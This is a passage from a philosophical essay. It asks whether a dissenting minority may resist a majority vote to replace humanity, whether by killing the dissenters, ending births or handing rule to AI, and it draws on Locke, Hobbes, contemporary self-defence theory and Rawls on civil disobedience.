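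Other passages seem to count against the dissenters. In section 243, Locke says that the power each person gave to society can never return to individuals while the society lasts. In section 168, to reassure readers who feared constant disorder, he says that the right to resist does not operate until the majority feel the grievance and are tired of it. In section 230, he warns that turbulent men who stir up trouble before the harm is general will bring about only their own "just ruin and perdition".

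The American political theorist Willmoore Kendall argued in *John Locke and the Doctrine of Majority-Rule* (1941) that, for Locke, individuals have no rights they can hold against the majority of their community, and the right to overthrow a government belongs to that majority. If Kendall is right, the dissenters have no Lockean case for resistance, because the majority is the only body entitled to find a breach of trust, and it has approved the policy.

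A. John Simmons, in *On the Edge of Anarchy* (1993), gives a much more individualist reading. People have rights before they have governments, and each consents to government for himself, on certain terms. A government that attacks an innocent person's rights breaks those terms with him, whether or not it keeps them with everyone else. He is then back in the state of nature in relation to that government and may defend himself, even if his neighbours are content.

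Simmons has good evidence in section 168, which also contains the remark about majorities. There Locke gives the appeal to heaven to the body of the people "or any single man" who has lost his rights and has no judge on earth to turn to. He adds that people cannot give up this judgement, since God never allowed a man to give another permission to destroy him. In section 241 he says that every man judges for himself whether somebody has entered a state of war with him. These statements are hard to reconcile with the view that a person needs the majority's permission to defend his life.

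In section 208, Locke says that even one or a few oppressed men have a right to defend themselves and to recover by force what the government has unlawfully taken. He expects them to use it seldom, because they would be sure to die. They can no more disturb a government, he says, than a raving madman can overturn a well-settled state, because the rest of the people don't feel concerned and won't follow them. He was predicting what a few victims could achieve, in order to persuade nervous readers that the right was safe to grant. On Locke's account, the minority in the running case still has this right, but his assurance that it would do little damage no longer holds, because that minority is two-fifths of the adult population and could disturb the government a great deal.

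I think the passages conflict less if we distinguish fighting off an attack on oneself from replacing the government for everybody. Section 243 is about replacing the government, and Locke has an obvious reason to leave that to the community, since a new government would rule people who never asked for it. Individuals never fully gave the community their power to defend themselves. According to section 129, a person who joins society lets its laws regulate how he preserves himself, but only as far as the preservation of himself and the others requires. Dissenters who stopped the government from killing them would be using a power they had kept. This would not give them a right to rule the six million, a conclusion Christiano also reached by a different argument.

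Locke never discusses a majority that votes to destroy its own society, but his argument does not require the guilty party to be a king or a small assembly. In section 201 he says that tyranny can be the work of one man or of many. In section 221 he counts it as a breach of trust when a legislature makes "any part of the community" the arbitrary master of other people's lives, and six million voters are a part of the community. He defends majority rule in section 98 on the grounds that a society would fall apart at once without it, and that we cannot suppose rational people set up societies only to dissolve them. The majority in version A would be using a rule meant to preserve the society in order to end it.

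Kendall ended his book by suggesting that Locke assumed most people are rational and just, and so never expected majority rule and individual rights to conflict. He may well be right, but if so, Locke's majoritarian passages are poor evidence about a case in which the two do conflict.

### If human lives do not belong to God

Many people now reject Locke's premise that God owns human lives, and some countries allow doctors to help patients die. Without that premise, a person may be entitled to end his own life or authorise someone else to end it. Section 23 then no longer shows that a vote for death is void.

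Section 135 also denies, separately from its point about suicide, that anyone has arbitrary power over another person's life. None of the six million has the right to kill an unwilling neighbour, so they cannot acquire that right by combining the rights they do have. Robert Nozick used a secular version of this reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where an organisation that protects people has only the rights its members could transfer to it. He also thought that people may consent to having almost anything done to themselves. Together, these views allow the six million in version A to arrange their own deaths, but not those of the four million or any children.

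If the dissenters give up the religious premise, they lose one reason to resist. Locke says in section 6 that everyone ought to preserve the rest of mankind as far as he can when his own preservation is not at stake. That would give the dissenters a reason, and perhaps a duty, to stop the majority from killing itself. On the secular version, they have no such reason once they are sure that the others have freely chosen to die.

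Locke's secular followers also have to meet an objection that Locke could ignore. If a person *can* give others power over his life, perhaps the dissenters did so by accepting a constitution that allows votes on replacement. Locke's remark about rational creatures rules out the suggestion that they did it tacitly, by living in the country and using its roads. The case of an immigrant who swore last year to uphold the constitution, including its clause on replacement, is harder. Locke could have called the oath void, like a contract to sell something the seller does not own. A secular follower needs another answer, and the best one is probably that a person may withdraw consent to his own death at any time before it happens. A patient who has signed the papers for an assisted death can still change his mind, and a doctor who then went ahead because of the signature would be a murderer. That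 answer seems right to me, but it is an addition to Locke's theory.

Scholars disagree about how much of Locke's theory holds without God. In *God, Locke, and Equality* (2002), Waldron argued that religious premises support Locke's belief in human equality and that secular thinkers would have trouble replacing them. Simmons had argued in *The Lockean Theory of Rights* (1992) that Locke also gives reasons an unbeliever can accept, such as the idea that people do not exist for one another's use. The dissenters in version A don't need to settle this dispute, because they need only the premise that one may not kill an innocent person who wants to live. Most of the six million presumably accepted that premise until the vote.

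### Children and self-government

In version B nobody dies early, so the dissenters would need a right to have descendants. Locke comes close to discussing such a right once, in the first of the *Two Treatises*. While attacking the claim that kings inherited their power from Adam, he asks why children inherit their parents' goods, when the goods might return to the common stock. He answers in section 88 that God gave people two powerful desires. The stronger is for self-preservation, which gives each person a right to use other creatures in order to live. The second is to have offspring and live on through their descendants, which gives children a claim to what their parents leave.

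Locke derives a right to stay alive from the desire for self-preservation. He uses the desire to have children to support a property right for children who have already been born, not a parallel right to have children. He was arguing with a royalist about inheritance and had no reason to imagine a government that wanted births to stop. The argument for a right to have children is even weaker without God, because Locke relied on God's purpose to turn the desire into a right, and people strongly desire many things that others have no duty to allow them.

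The dissenters can find better support in section 134, where Locke says the first natural law governing a legislature is the preservation of the society and, as far as the public good allows, of every person in it. Version B would end the society, so a government that carried it out would be breaking its trust even though it killed nobody. But the survival of the society is the community's business, and on this point the remarks about majorities have force. The dissenters' individual claim is narrower. Locke says in section 27 that every man has a property in his own person, so a couple may resist a forced operation because of what it does to them, whatever they think about posterity.

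On Locke's theory, the six million votes for rule by AI in version C might be no worse than votes for a royal family, because he lets the people choose any form of government, including a hereditary monarchy. Section 141 forbids a legislature to transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else, and section 217 treats delivering the people into subjection to a foreign power as the end of the government. But both sections limit legislatures, and in version C the people themselves made the choice.

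On Locke's account, whether a majority may put an AI in power depends on what the AI could do to its subjects. Locke denies in section 149 that any person or society can deliver its preservation to the "absolute will and arbitrary dominion" of another, and he thinks that the people always keep the power to remove rulers who betray them. This would permit an AI that governed by settled laws and that people could still remove if it turned on them. If nobody could ever remove it, the voters would have tried to give away something they had no power to give. Locke goes further in section 17, where he says that a person may treat anyone who tries to gain absolute power over him as a threat to his life, since he has no reason to think that the other would stop at taking his freedom. A benevolent AI would somewhat weaken that inference, but a dissenter could answer that he would have to trust forever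 that it was benevolent.

### Hobbes's two permissions

Thomas Hobbes had watched England fight a civil war, and in *Leviathan* (1651) he argued against rebellion and defended a sovereign, whether a king or an assembly, with almost unlimited power. Once a majority has chosen the sovereign, he says in chapter 18, anyone who voted against it must accept everything it does or "justly be destroyed by the rest". Hobbes treats each subject as the author of the sovereign's acts, and concludes that the sovereign cannot wrong a subject. In chapter 21 he applies this to King David, who had his innocent soldier Uriah killed. Hobbes says that David wronged God but did Uriah no injury.

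Uriah could nevertheless have fought back. Hobbes argues in chapter 14 that nobody can give up the right to resist people who come to kill him. Giving up a right is a voluntary act, and everyone acts voluntarily for some good to himself, but there is no such good in letting himself be killed. Anyone who seems to have promised not to resist cannot have understood what he was saying. This argument does not hold for all human beings. Martyrs and people who would gladly die for their children are exceptions, and the six million may be too. But the dissenters have said on record that they see no good to themselves in dying, so the argument works well enough for them.

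Hobbes and Locke agree that people cannot sign away their lives, but they disagree about whether a majority may take them. Locke thinks a government can get a right to kill only from its members, who have none to give. For Hobbes, people without a government have a right to everything, "even to one another's body". The sovereign can therefore start with a right to kill, which its subjects strengthen by giving up their own. But Hobbes is inconsistent, because he also says that Uriah himself gave David the right to kill him. *The Rights To Punish and Resist Punishment in Hobbes's Leviathan* examines this tension as a crisis in the theory.

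If both rights stand, the majority and the dissenters are in the position of the two boxers. The decision is legitimate, but the dissenters have no duty to submit to it. Hobbes favored government about as strongly as a philosopher can, so it will be hard to derive such a duty from a theory that gives more weight to the individual.

The other two duties still hold in part. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects* Hobbes says that a subject who lets the sovereign kill him or his fellow has not thereby promised to do the killing himself. He may refuse a dangerous or dishonourable order unless his refusal would defeat the purpose of having a sovereign, which is peace at home and defence against enemies. When the country needs everyone who can fight, they must all fight. A clerk may refuse a government order to help with version A, because the killing defends nobody.

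Hobbes is strictest about resistance on behalf of other people. No one may resist the sovereign to protect another man, guilty or innocent, since a government that had to fight every prisoner's friends could protect nobody. But he makes an exception when a great many people have rebelled, or have committed a crime for which each of them expects to die. They may join together and defend one another, because all of them are defending their own lives. He allows this to guilty men, so he can hardly refuse it to dissenters who have done nothing wrong. In version A all four million face death, so they may all fight together. The article on punishment calls this problem of collective resistance the "Medellin Cartel crisis", which suggests how uncomfortable it is for a defender of strong government.

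Hobbes's exception lasts only as long as the danger. If the sovereign offers a man a pardon, he loses the plea of self-defence and may not go on fighting for those who have received no such offer. A government carrying out version A could break up the resistance by exempting its most capable members, a few at a time. A mother who had been offered a pardon would have no liberty to defend a son who had not. Few people would accept that, which suggests that Hobbes leaves out something important about why we defend each other.

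Hobbes gives the dissenters much less in the other versions. He extends the right of resistance to wounds, chains and imprisonment, partly because a man under attack can't tell whether his attackers mean to kill him. That would cover a forced sterilisation in version B, but not a tax on children or the loss of a job, and he thinks the sovereign could remove any right to have a family by passing a law. In version C he sides with the majority, because a sovereign may transfer its power and subjects owe obedience to whoever can protect them, which by assumption the AI can. Wagner, in *Laws Living and Armed*, reads him as also requiring subjects to defend absolute sovereignty against a sovereign who tries to limit it. Dissenters who followed that reading might have to oppose a half-finished transfer that left nobody in charge, but they would have no objection to a complete one.

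The difference between Locke and Hobbes matters most to people who are not in danger themselves. Suppose the government exempts a retired nurse from version A, and she hides her neighbour in the cellar and bars the door against the men who come for him. Hobbes thinks she has no liberty to do this. Locke counts the men as aggressors, and he says in section 16 that anyone who joins in the victim's defence may also use force against them.

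## Self-defence against a threat the majority has approved

Most philosophers who write about self-defence today would agree with Locke that the nurse may bar her door. They can reach that answer without his social contract by asking whether force against the men outside would wrong them, just as they would ask about a burglar or an invading soldier.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives two main justifications for harming someone without his consent. The first is that he is liable to the harm, meaning that in the circumstances he has no right against it. Suppose a man is trying to murder a rival out of jealousy, and the rival can save himself only by killing him. The attacker is liable to be killed, so he has no grounds to complain, claim compensation or fight back. The second justification is that the harm is the lesser evil. Suppose a runaway trolley is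 heading for five people, and an engineer can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. If she may turn it, that is because she prevents far more harm than she causes, not because of anything the workman has done. He keeps his right not to be killed, so she wrongs him even if she acts correctly.

In version A, the dissenters would mainly appeal to liability, since they believe the people coming to kill them have no right to. Supporters of replacement might argue on lesser-evil grounds that what the successors will achieve outweighs the dissenters' rights.

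### What makes an attacker liable

Judith Thomson held that an attacker is liable to defensive killing because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed, even if he is not at fault or not acting at all. Jeff McMahan's *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005) adapts one of her cases. A villain pushes a fat man off a cliff while you lie below with your leg in traction. The man will crush you and survive the fall unless you impale him on your sun umbrella. On Thomson's view you may do so, because he has no right to kill you.

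McMahan thinks this goes too far, because the fat man has no more control over where he lands than a falling boulder has, and a boulder cannot violate your rights even if it kills you. He proposes that people are liable only if they are morally responsible for the threat, through something they did without objective justification, and the victim is not liable to the harm they threaten. Whether an act is objectively justified depends on the facts, including facts the person could not have known.

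People can be responsible in this sense without being to blame. Suppose a careful driver in a well-maintained car loses control through freak bad luck and is about to hit a pedestrian. He chose to drive a heavy machine, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others, and the pedestrian imposed no comparable risk on him. McMahan admits that this difference is small, but because one of them has to die, he thinks it fairer that the driver should. He thinks a man is not liable, however, if a villain has secretly wired his phone to a bomb that his call will set off. Nobody expects a phone call to kill, so the caller is not responsible for the danger.

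Jonathan Quong thinks the driver keeps his right to life. In his view, people become liable by treating someone as if he lacked a right that he has. A householder does this when she attacks a harmless stranger whom she mistakes for his identical twin, an escaped murderer. Her attack would be permissible only if the stranger had lost his right to life, and he hasn't. The driver doesn't rely on a mistake like this, since society permits careful driving despite its risks. Quong still allows you to kill the falling man because he thinks each person may give extra weight to his own life. But the falling man may do the same, so if he had a weapon, he could use it against you.

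These theories were developed for unusual accidents, and they differ much less about an official who intends to kill the nurse's neighbour, knowing that the neighbour is innocent and wants to live. For Thomson, the official is about to violate the neighbour's right. For McMahan, the official is responsible for an unjust threat, and for Quong, he acts as if the neighbour had no right to life. On all three accounts, he is liable to defensive harm unless the vote makes a moral difference.

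### Whether the vote protects those who carry it out

The vote changes the position of the people who want to die, because a victim can normally refuse to let others defend him, and a majority of the ten million have in effect done so. But they cannot refuse on behalf of the rest. Philosophers test this with the case of a man who is beating his five adult children. Four of them competently refuse a neighbour's help and one asks for it. Many people think the neighbour may use force to protect the fifth, and some philosophers conclude that a majority cannot veto the defence of a minority.

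The refusals may still limit what the dissenters can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Jonathan Parry the view that a defender may not count the benefit to people who have refused it. On this view, dissenters whose defence put a bystander at risk could not justify the risk by citing ten million lives saved. They could count only the four million, the children, and anyone who had voted yes but since changed their mind.

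The vote might also protect officials by giving them a status that private killers lack. Jason Brennan, a political philosopher at Georgetown University, denies that any such status exists. His "parity thesis" holds that whenever you may kill a civilian to stop his unjust acts, you may also kill an official to stop the same acts. He applies it to police officers, generals, lawmakers and heads of government, in reasonably just democracies as well as tyrannies.

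Brennan takes each feature that might give officials immunity from defensive force and asks whether a private person with that feature would be immune. The risk of provoking the government to do worse things does not make it immune, since resisting the mafia carries the same risk and few people conclude that the mafia is immune. Brennan allows, though, that people must sometimes put up with one injustice to avoid a much worse one. The same method works on the vote. If ten people on a remote farm vote by six to four that all ten shall die, and the six set about it, the vote does not make the six immune from defensive force by the other four.

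*When All Else Fails*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of Brennan's 2018 book of the same name, raises the suspicion that the parity thesis is close to a disguised tautology, though the reviewer is an avowed anarchist who agrees with Brennan's conclusions. Suppose a critic names a feature that makes officials immune. If a private person with that feature would not be immune, Brennan says that the feature is irrelevant. If the private person would be immune, Brennan says that officials and private people are still on a par. Neither answer could refute him, so the thesis amounts to little more than the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way.

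The charge seems right, and it matters in the running case. Parity leaves open whether a fair national vote itself protects those who act on its result. A critic can reply to the farm example as defenders of democracy reply to Huemer's bar bill, by saying that citizens have to share a government. To answer him, the dissenters need an argument about the limits of democratic authority, such as Christiano's or Locke's. They can then use Brennan's thesis to reject the further claim that an official's office protects him even when the order he carries out binds nobody.

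Brennan's harshest critics think he underrates what governments do for people who disagree. Simone Sepe, in *When All Else Fails*, a less friendly review of the same book, warns of the disorder that would follow if citizens used force whenever they judged it justified. Suppose a passer-by sees an officer using force on a suspect, thinks it unjust, and attacks the officer. A second passer-by takes the first for a criminal and attacks him. Sepe also notes Brennan's admission that officers often know more than onlookers, and asks why that isn't enough to give them immunity.

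The argument from knowledge has little force in version A, because the onlookers know from the ballot what the official is doing and why. The argument from disorder is more serious. Many citizens will believe that a fair vote binds everyone, and some of them will treat a dissenter who fights an official as the aggressor. Dissenters may also mistake an official on ordinary business for one who has come to kill. These risks are good reasons for caution in using force, but they give an innocent person little reason to let himself be killed, since he would not live to benefit from the order his death preserves. Sepe also assumes that laws are not egregiously unjust and expects governments to correct the worst abuses by their officials, whereas in version A the killing is government policy.

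Brennan defends only force that stops a particular injustice, so a dissenter could not cite him in support of revenge on people who voted yes. He does not discuss force that punishes officials, changes policy or overthrows a government, and he takes no position on how often defensive force is justified.

### Attackers who are justified, or believe they are

The dissenters' position is harder to defend if the officials are doing the right thing. McMahan imagines a bomber pilot in a just war who has orders to destroy a military facility on the enemy's border. The explosion will also kill innocent civilians living just across the border in a neutral country. They are not his target, and the raid is important enough to justify their deaths. The civilians learn of the raid too late to flee, but they have an anti-aircraft gun and could shoot him down.

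McMahan's account implies that the pilot is not liable to be killed, because nobody loses his right to life by acting justifiably. But most people find it hard to believe that the civilians must let themselves be bombed. In 2005 McMahan suggested that people may defend themselves against being wronged, even by someone who is justified in wronging them. He allowed, though, that a mission might be so important that they had to accept their deaths. If the civilians may shoot, the pilot may also shoot first to protect himself, since he is not liable either. Disinterested outsiders must not intervene, because they may not kill someone to stop him from doing what is justified.

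Several philosophers reject this. Uwe Steinhoff argued that if responsibility for a threat of wrongful harm makes people liable, then pilots like this one are liable too. In *Justification and Liability in War*, McMahan replied that justice gives no reason to direct unavoidable harm towards someone who acts with justification. Steinhoff's supporters point out that people whose rights are overridden by a justified act can usually claim compensation, which suggests that the act still does them an injustice. Yet when the state demolishes a family's house to build a road, the family can claim compensation but has no right to fight off the demolition crew.

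Helen Frowe takes the strictest view. She argues that killing someone is usually required when it is the lesser evil, and that morality cannot require the engineer to turn the trolley while permitting the workman to stop her. By 2014 McMahan had moved part of the way towards Frowe. He held that the workman may not kill the engineer, but may save himself by jamming the switch without harming her, even if the five then die.

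Version A resembles the bombing raid only if killing the dissenters is justified, and the vote alone does not show that it is. The officials would kill the dissenters on purpose, whereas the pilot does not aim at the civilians. The engineer saves five people who would otherwise die, but the successors would not lose anything in the same sense if nobody built them. Someone who thinks creating splendid lives matters as much as saving existing ones could still claim that the killing is justified, but would need to explain why the same reasoning does not let us kill ordinary people to make room for happier ones.

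If he did succeed, McMahan's original view would have an ugly result. The dissenters and the officials would be permitted to fight each other, with neither side liable. The exempted nurse would have to stay out of the fight, as she would on Hobbes's view. On Frowe's view, the dissenters would not be permitted to fight at all.

More probably, the officials would be wrong but have reasons to believe they were right. They would be obeying a lawful order, after an honest vote count, in a country where most people agreed with them. David Estlund argued in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007) that a soldier can have a duty to obey an order to fight an unjust war, provided that a suitable democratic process has honestly considered whether the war is just. An official in version A could make a similar argument if the voters had considered whether they were entitled to kill the dissenters,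 and not only whether they wanted replacement.

McMahan treats a reasonable mistake as an excuse, and excuses do not remove liability, so the stranger may defend himself against the householder however sensible her fear was. The official's excuse is also weaker than hers. She is mistaken about the facts, and would be acting well if they were as she believes. The official knows that the man in the cellar is innocent and does not consent, but wrongly believes that he may kill such a person.

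Quong's theory has trouble with this official. If he believes that the vote cancelled the dissenters' right to life, he treats them as lacking a right that they have, and he is liable. If he believes that they still have the right but that the successors' future outweighs it, he does not treat them as lacking it, and Quong's theory seems to leave him immune. It is very odd that an official could become immune by changing his reason for killing the same person. David Clark has raised this objection to Quong in general terms, and it is especially strong in version A.

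Another way to allow for honest mistakes is to reduce how much harm a person is liable to. In *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, Bazargan (2014) multiplies the harm someone threatens by his degree of responsibility for it. Someone who is 5 per cent responsible for threatening one death is liable to no more harm than someone fully responsible for threatening a harm one-twentieth as bad (Bazargan's example is a broken wrist). If he threatens twenty lives, 5 per cent of that harm is one death, so he is liable to be killed. Bazargan offers the percentages only as illustrations, but an excuse that reduced responsibility to a twentieth would do little to protect an official who was about to kill hundreds of people in version A.

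### Who is liable in version A

Suppose that Ben voted yes and has done nothing about replacement since. If he had voted no, the result would have been 5,999,999 to 4,000,001, and replacement would still have gone ahead. More than a million yes voters would have had to switch sides to reverse the outcome. McMahan (2011) uses this point in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* to defend civilians whose country is fighting an unjust war. He says that a single vote almost never affects whether the war happens, and most voters have many other issues in mind.

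If the six million share responsibility equally for the death of one particular dissenter, Ben's share is one six-millionth, which on Bazargan's formula would not make him liable to even a scratch. But this protects him less than it first seems to, because the decision threatens four million dissenters, and his combined share for them is two-thirds of a death. Adding the country's children could bring that to a whole death. If Ben reasonably trusted the vote and bears only 5 per cent of full responsibility, his combined share for the dissenters falls to one-thirtieth of a death, which is less than the broken wrist. If he voted out of hatred for them, it isn't reduced.

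The figures look worse for Ben if we calculate them from the day before the vote. Suppose that every result between 60–40 in favour and 60–40 against was equally likely. Ben's vote would then decide the matter in one of about two million possible results. In a contest that close, about five million people would face death against their will. By voting yes, Ben therefore caused an expected two and a half deaths, which is a terrible risk to impose on other people.

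McMahan's answer to this comes from a case about driving. Two drivers take the same risk, but one loses control and is about to hit the other. Only the driver who now threatens a life is liable. By the time the dissenters consider using force, the count has shown that Ben's vote did not decide the outcome, so by the same reasoning he would not be liable.

Some philosophers deny that liability depends on causing anything. In Justice Everywhere's *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, Lars Christie argues that people who try to contribute to an unjust war are liable even if their efforts achieve nothing. Bazargan (2013) argues in *Complicitous Liability in War* that soldiers who contribute very little can still be liable for what others do as part of a joint project. A gang's lookout who falls asleep during a robbery is liable along with the robbers because he joined to do his part. Campaigners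 for replacement might resemble the lookout, though someone who voted without joining a campaign resembles him less.

The best reason not to harm Ben is that killing him would not save anybody, however large his share was. McMahan holds that a person cannot be liable to be killed if killing him would be ineffective, even if he has culpably supported an unjust war. A hypothetical drowning shows why effectiveness matters more than the size of the share. A murderer holds his victim down in a bath while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water, and 100 litres would be enough to drown the victim. No single helper makes a difference, but it seems that the victim may kill one of them if that would let him escape. Ben has already made his contribution, and killing him would not reduce the threat.

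For the same reason, there is no lesser-evil case for killing him. Bazargan suggests, as an illustration, that killing someone who is not liable might be justified only if it saved ten others. Killing Ben would save no one and could help only by terrifying the survivors into changing their minds, which would use his death as a message to them. Secret ballots make this even harder to defend, because attackers could not tell who voted yes. An attack on the voting public would also kill children and dissenters, since four in ten adults voted no.

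Legislators differ from Ben because they are fewer and may still be able to stop what they started. Their distance from the killing does not exempt them from defensive force. McMahan imagines an official who writes dishonest legal arguments so that the state can torture suspects. If a prisoner could avoid torture only by harming this official proportionately, he would not wrong the official by doing so, even though someone else would do the torturing. A minister who knowingly drafts the rules for killing the dissenters is in a similar position, but a minister in the same government who voted against those rules in the legislature is not.

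In *Causal Contribution in War*, Beebee and Kaiserman (2020) propose measuring such differences by taking the probability of the outcome given each person's act and dividing it by the sum of these probabilities for everyone whose acts were needed. In a cabinet of five that must be unanimous, for example, a measure might have a 90 per cent chance of passing given the leader's support and a 45 per cent chance given the support of any one of the others. The five figures add up to 270, so the leader's share would be a third and each of the others' a sixth. But they warn that such shares depend heavily on circumstances, and they doubt that the method can draw neat moral distinctions between kinds of people. The method also doesn't show whether force against a minister would help. Once the law has passed and others are carrying it out, harming him would usually achieve no more than harming Ben.

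The officials who come to kill are the most clearly liable, since stopping them stops the killing. Some philosophers think that only these officials and those working closely with them are liable to lethal force. This seems too narrow when one person makes poisoned arrows for another to fire, knowing what they are for. A clerk who draws up the list of addresses is more like the maker of the arrows than like Ben. A clerk who pays the wages of the whole civil service, including those who do the killing, also contributes to many good things, and McMahan thinks that, for similar reasons, people do not become liable by paying their taxes.

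An engineer's responsibility also depends on what he knows. Someone who knowingly designs the means of killing after the vote is responsible for the threat. If he wrote useful software years earlier and the government now uses it for killing, he is closer to the man with the phone. An engineer who builds AI systems today is in neither position. Nobody has ordered version A, and people who fear where his work may lead can argue, campaign and go to court. McMahan's theory would not permit even those who think his work dangerous to hurt him, because it allows harm only when that would avert an unjust threat and gentler means would not.

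The AI successors are the hardest to classify. If they are not persons and have no interests of their own, disabling one is property damage. If they are persons, and they choose to kill people they could have spared, they are as liable as human officials. But if their makers built them so that they cannot refuse or cannot understand what they are doing, they are like the falling man. Thomson and Quong would both let the dissenters destroy them, though on Quong's view a successor could permissibly fight back. McMahan's theory implies that they are not liable, since a person who has no control over the threat he poses has done nothing to lose his rights.

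In *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, Lang (2017) thinks that the debate has focused too much on the attacker. In his view, the most important fact is that the person under attack is not liable to be killed. This approach favours a dissenter facing an innocent machine, because it does not depend on the machine being at fault.

The successors may also have no part in the killing, if human officials do all of it and the successors only take over afterwards. They would then be bystanders who benefit. Lang describes a man fleeing a murderer across a rope bridge that can hold only one person, with a stranger already on it. Thomson held that the man may not shake the stranger off to save himself. Destroying innocent successors to remove the majority's reason for going ahead would be worse, because the dissenters would be using those deaths as a means.

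Only a lesser-evil argument could justify destroying innocent successors, and it would depend heavily on the numbers. If destroying a hundred of them were the only way to save four million people, the dissenters would save 40,000 lives for each one they took, far more than Bazargan's ten to one. If there were already as many successors as dissenters, the argument would fail. And if people could switch a successor off and restart it later without loss, they would have no excuse for destroying it.

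### Proportionality, necessity and imminence

Defensive harm must be proportionate even when the attacker is liable to it, so a woman may not kill a man to prevent a slap. Philosophers distinguish harm to the attacker, which may exceed the harm he threatens, from harm to bystanders, which must be justified as the lesser evil. Killing an official to stop him from killing an innocent person is normally proportionate, but blowing up the street he is standing in, and killing bystanders, is not. How far this reasoning applies to threats that kill no one is a separate question.

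Version A also raises the question of how many attackers a victim may kill. One innocent victim may kill several people who are trying to murder him, and if each killing is proportionate on its own, it is hard to see how the killings could be disproportionate together. Frances Kamm accepts this and compares the victim with each attacker separately. Other philosophers think there must be a limit, especially when the attackers are only partly to blame. A government programme could involve thousands of officials who believe they are doing their duty, so this disagreement would affect how many people the dissenters could justifiably kill, even in their own defence.

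Force must also be necessary, so defenders must use the least harmful means that would work. Theorists usually give less weight to harm to a liable attacker. You may break a murderer's leg to save your life, even if you could have saved it by jumping off a ledge and breaking your own arm. The chance of success also matters. If killing an attacker is 90 per cent likely to save you and breaking his arm only 10 per cent likely, killing him may be necessary. If breaking his arm were 70 per cent likely to work, it would be much less clear that you may kill him.

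In version A, this rules out violence as long as a court order has a good chance of stopping the programme. If the courts fail but the dissenters could stop it by obstructing a building or disabling equipment, they may do that but may not kill the staff. A lesser measure need not be certain to succeed or save everyone at once. If it delays the killing long enough for a court to rule or for voters to reconsider, the dissenters have gained time to try something else without anyone dying.

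Philosophers disagree about why it is wrong to harm an attacker when a gentler defence would work. McMahan holds that an attacker is liable to be killed only if killing him is necessary, so an official whom the dissenters could have stopped with a locked gate was never liable to be killed. On that view, it seems he might even be entitled to defend himself. Others hold that he remains liable but that killing him is wrong for a different reason. Quong thinks even a culpable attacker keeps a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm that others could easily avoid inflicting. On all of these views, the dissenters would act wrongly if they killed him.

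The dissenters also cannot make force necessary by throwing away their alternatives. Suppose a man under attack has a stun gun and a pistol, destroys the stun gun, and then says he had to shoot. Most people would not accept that shooting was necessary. The same objection applies to a group that refuses to go to court, because it expects to lose or prefers to fight, when a judge would have suspended the programme. The dissenters do not have to try remedies that are certain to fail, but disliking the court is not enough evidence that a case would fail.

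Lang lists imminence as a third condition alongside necessity and proportionality, and criminal law usually requires it too. A threat is imminent when it is about to be carried out. Many theorists treat imminence mainly as evidence of necessity, because a threat that is still months away can often be stopped peacefully. They can then explain why a captive whose kidnapper will kill him on Friday may use force on Monday if that is his only way to escape. If imminence were a separate requirement, he would have to wait until it was too late.

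Suppose the government in version A announces that the killing will begin in a year. The dissenters are not in the captive's position if, during that year, judges can still hear them, officials can resign and voters can change their minds. They come closer to it if the government sets a date after which nothing could stop the programme. Even then, the captive's example supports only the least force that would preserve a way for them to avoid being killed. If damaging a machine would do that, they may not injure the person who guards it.

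## Civil disobedience as a limit on how dissenters may resist

Someone can agree that the vote gives the dissenters no duty to die and still deny that they may hurt the guard. On this middle position, they may break the law to oppose replacement, and go to prison for it in large numbers, but they may not attack people. The position suits anyone who respects majority rule and thinks that a majority can do something monstrous. It is close to a view that HistPhil's *Uncivil Civil Society* (2021) describes as widespread: protest in a liberal democracy should generally stay within the law, because mass disobedience could destabilise society, and disobedience is tolerable only so far as it is civil.

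### Rawls on disobedience as an appeal

The American philosopher John Rawls gave this view its standard form in sections 55 to 59 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also circulated separately as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*. He defined civil disobedience as public, non-violent and conscientious law-breaking with a political purpose, usually to change a law or policy. The protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice by telling it that it is violating principles both sides share. They need not break the law they object to. Someone who opposes a harsh treason law should not commit treason, but he might trespass or break a traffic rule to make his case.

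Rawls treats civil disobedience as a kind of public speech, and most of his restrictions follow from that. Protesters must act openly, give fair notice, and avoid violence, because injuring people is incompatible with appealing to them. They must also accept the legal penalty, which helps show that they are sincere and that they respect the law in general, even as they break part of it.

Rawls contrasts the civil disobedient with the militant, who thinks that the majority's sense of justice is mistaken or has no effect. The militant therefore tries to force change through disruption and resistance rather than appeal to that sense of justice. He may evade punishment because he rejects the system that imposes it. Rawls says that militant action is surely justified in certain circumstances, but he does not examine those circumstances.

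He also separates civil disobedience from conscientious refusal, in which a person disobeys an order and may have no hope of changing anyone's mind. His examples include refusing to obey a law that requires us to help enslave another person or to submit to slavery ourselves. A dissenter in version A could therefore refuse both to help with the killing and to go to his own death, without first exhausting the legal remedies.

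Civil disobedience normally has to meet three conditions. The protesters should be opposing a serious and clear injustice, such as the denial of a basic liberty, rather than a tax policy whose effects are open to reasonable dispute. They should already have tried ordinary political appeals in good faith and found the majority immovable or indifferent. If several minorities have equally good claims, they should coordinate so that their combined protests do not destroy respect for a just constitution.

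Versions A and C meet the first condition, because they take away people's lives or their political liberty. In version B, forced sterilisation meets it, but ending public funding for fertility clinics does not. It is less clear that the second condition is met, because losing one referendum does not show that the majority will never listen to the dissenters. But Rawls drops this condition in extreme cases. If a legislature banned the religion of a weak and defenceless minority, he would not expect the minority to rely on normal politics, and he thinks that even civil disobedience might be "much too mild". The same exception should cover people whom the government intends to kill, since their case is at least as extreme.

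### The nearly just society

Rawls designed his account of civil disobedience only for citizens of a nearly just society who accept its constitution. People in such a society have a duty to comply with majority decisions and a duty to oppose injustice. Rawls asked what they should do when these duties conflict, which can happen only where there is a duty to comply.

In *Disaggregating Political Authority*, Jubb (2019) says critics often overlook that Rawls's restrictions on protest apply only to nearly just societies. Jubb finds three tests of near justice in Rawls's text. A society must not be run on principles that favour narrow class interests. The burdens of injustice must fall more or less evenly on different groups over time. And nobody should have to accept the denial of their basic liberties. Jubb thinks that most existing democracies fail these tests and that Rawls's restrictions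 therefore do not apply to them.

The country in the running case might have passed all three tests the day before the vote, but it fails the third once its government starts to carry out version A. The philosopher most often cited for the limits of civil disobedience would therefore not impose those limits on people facing death.

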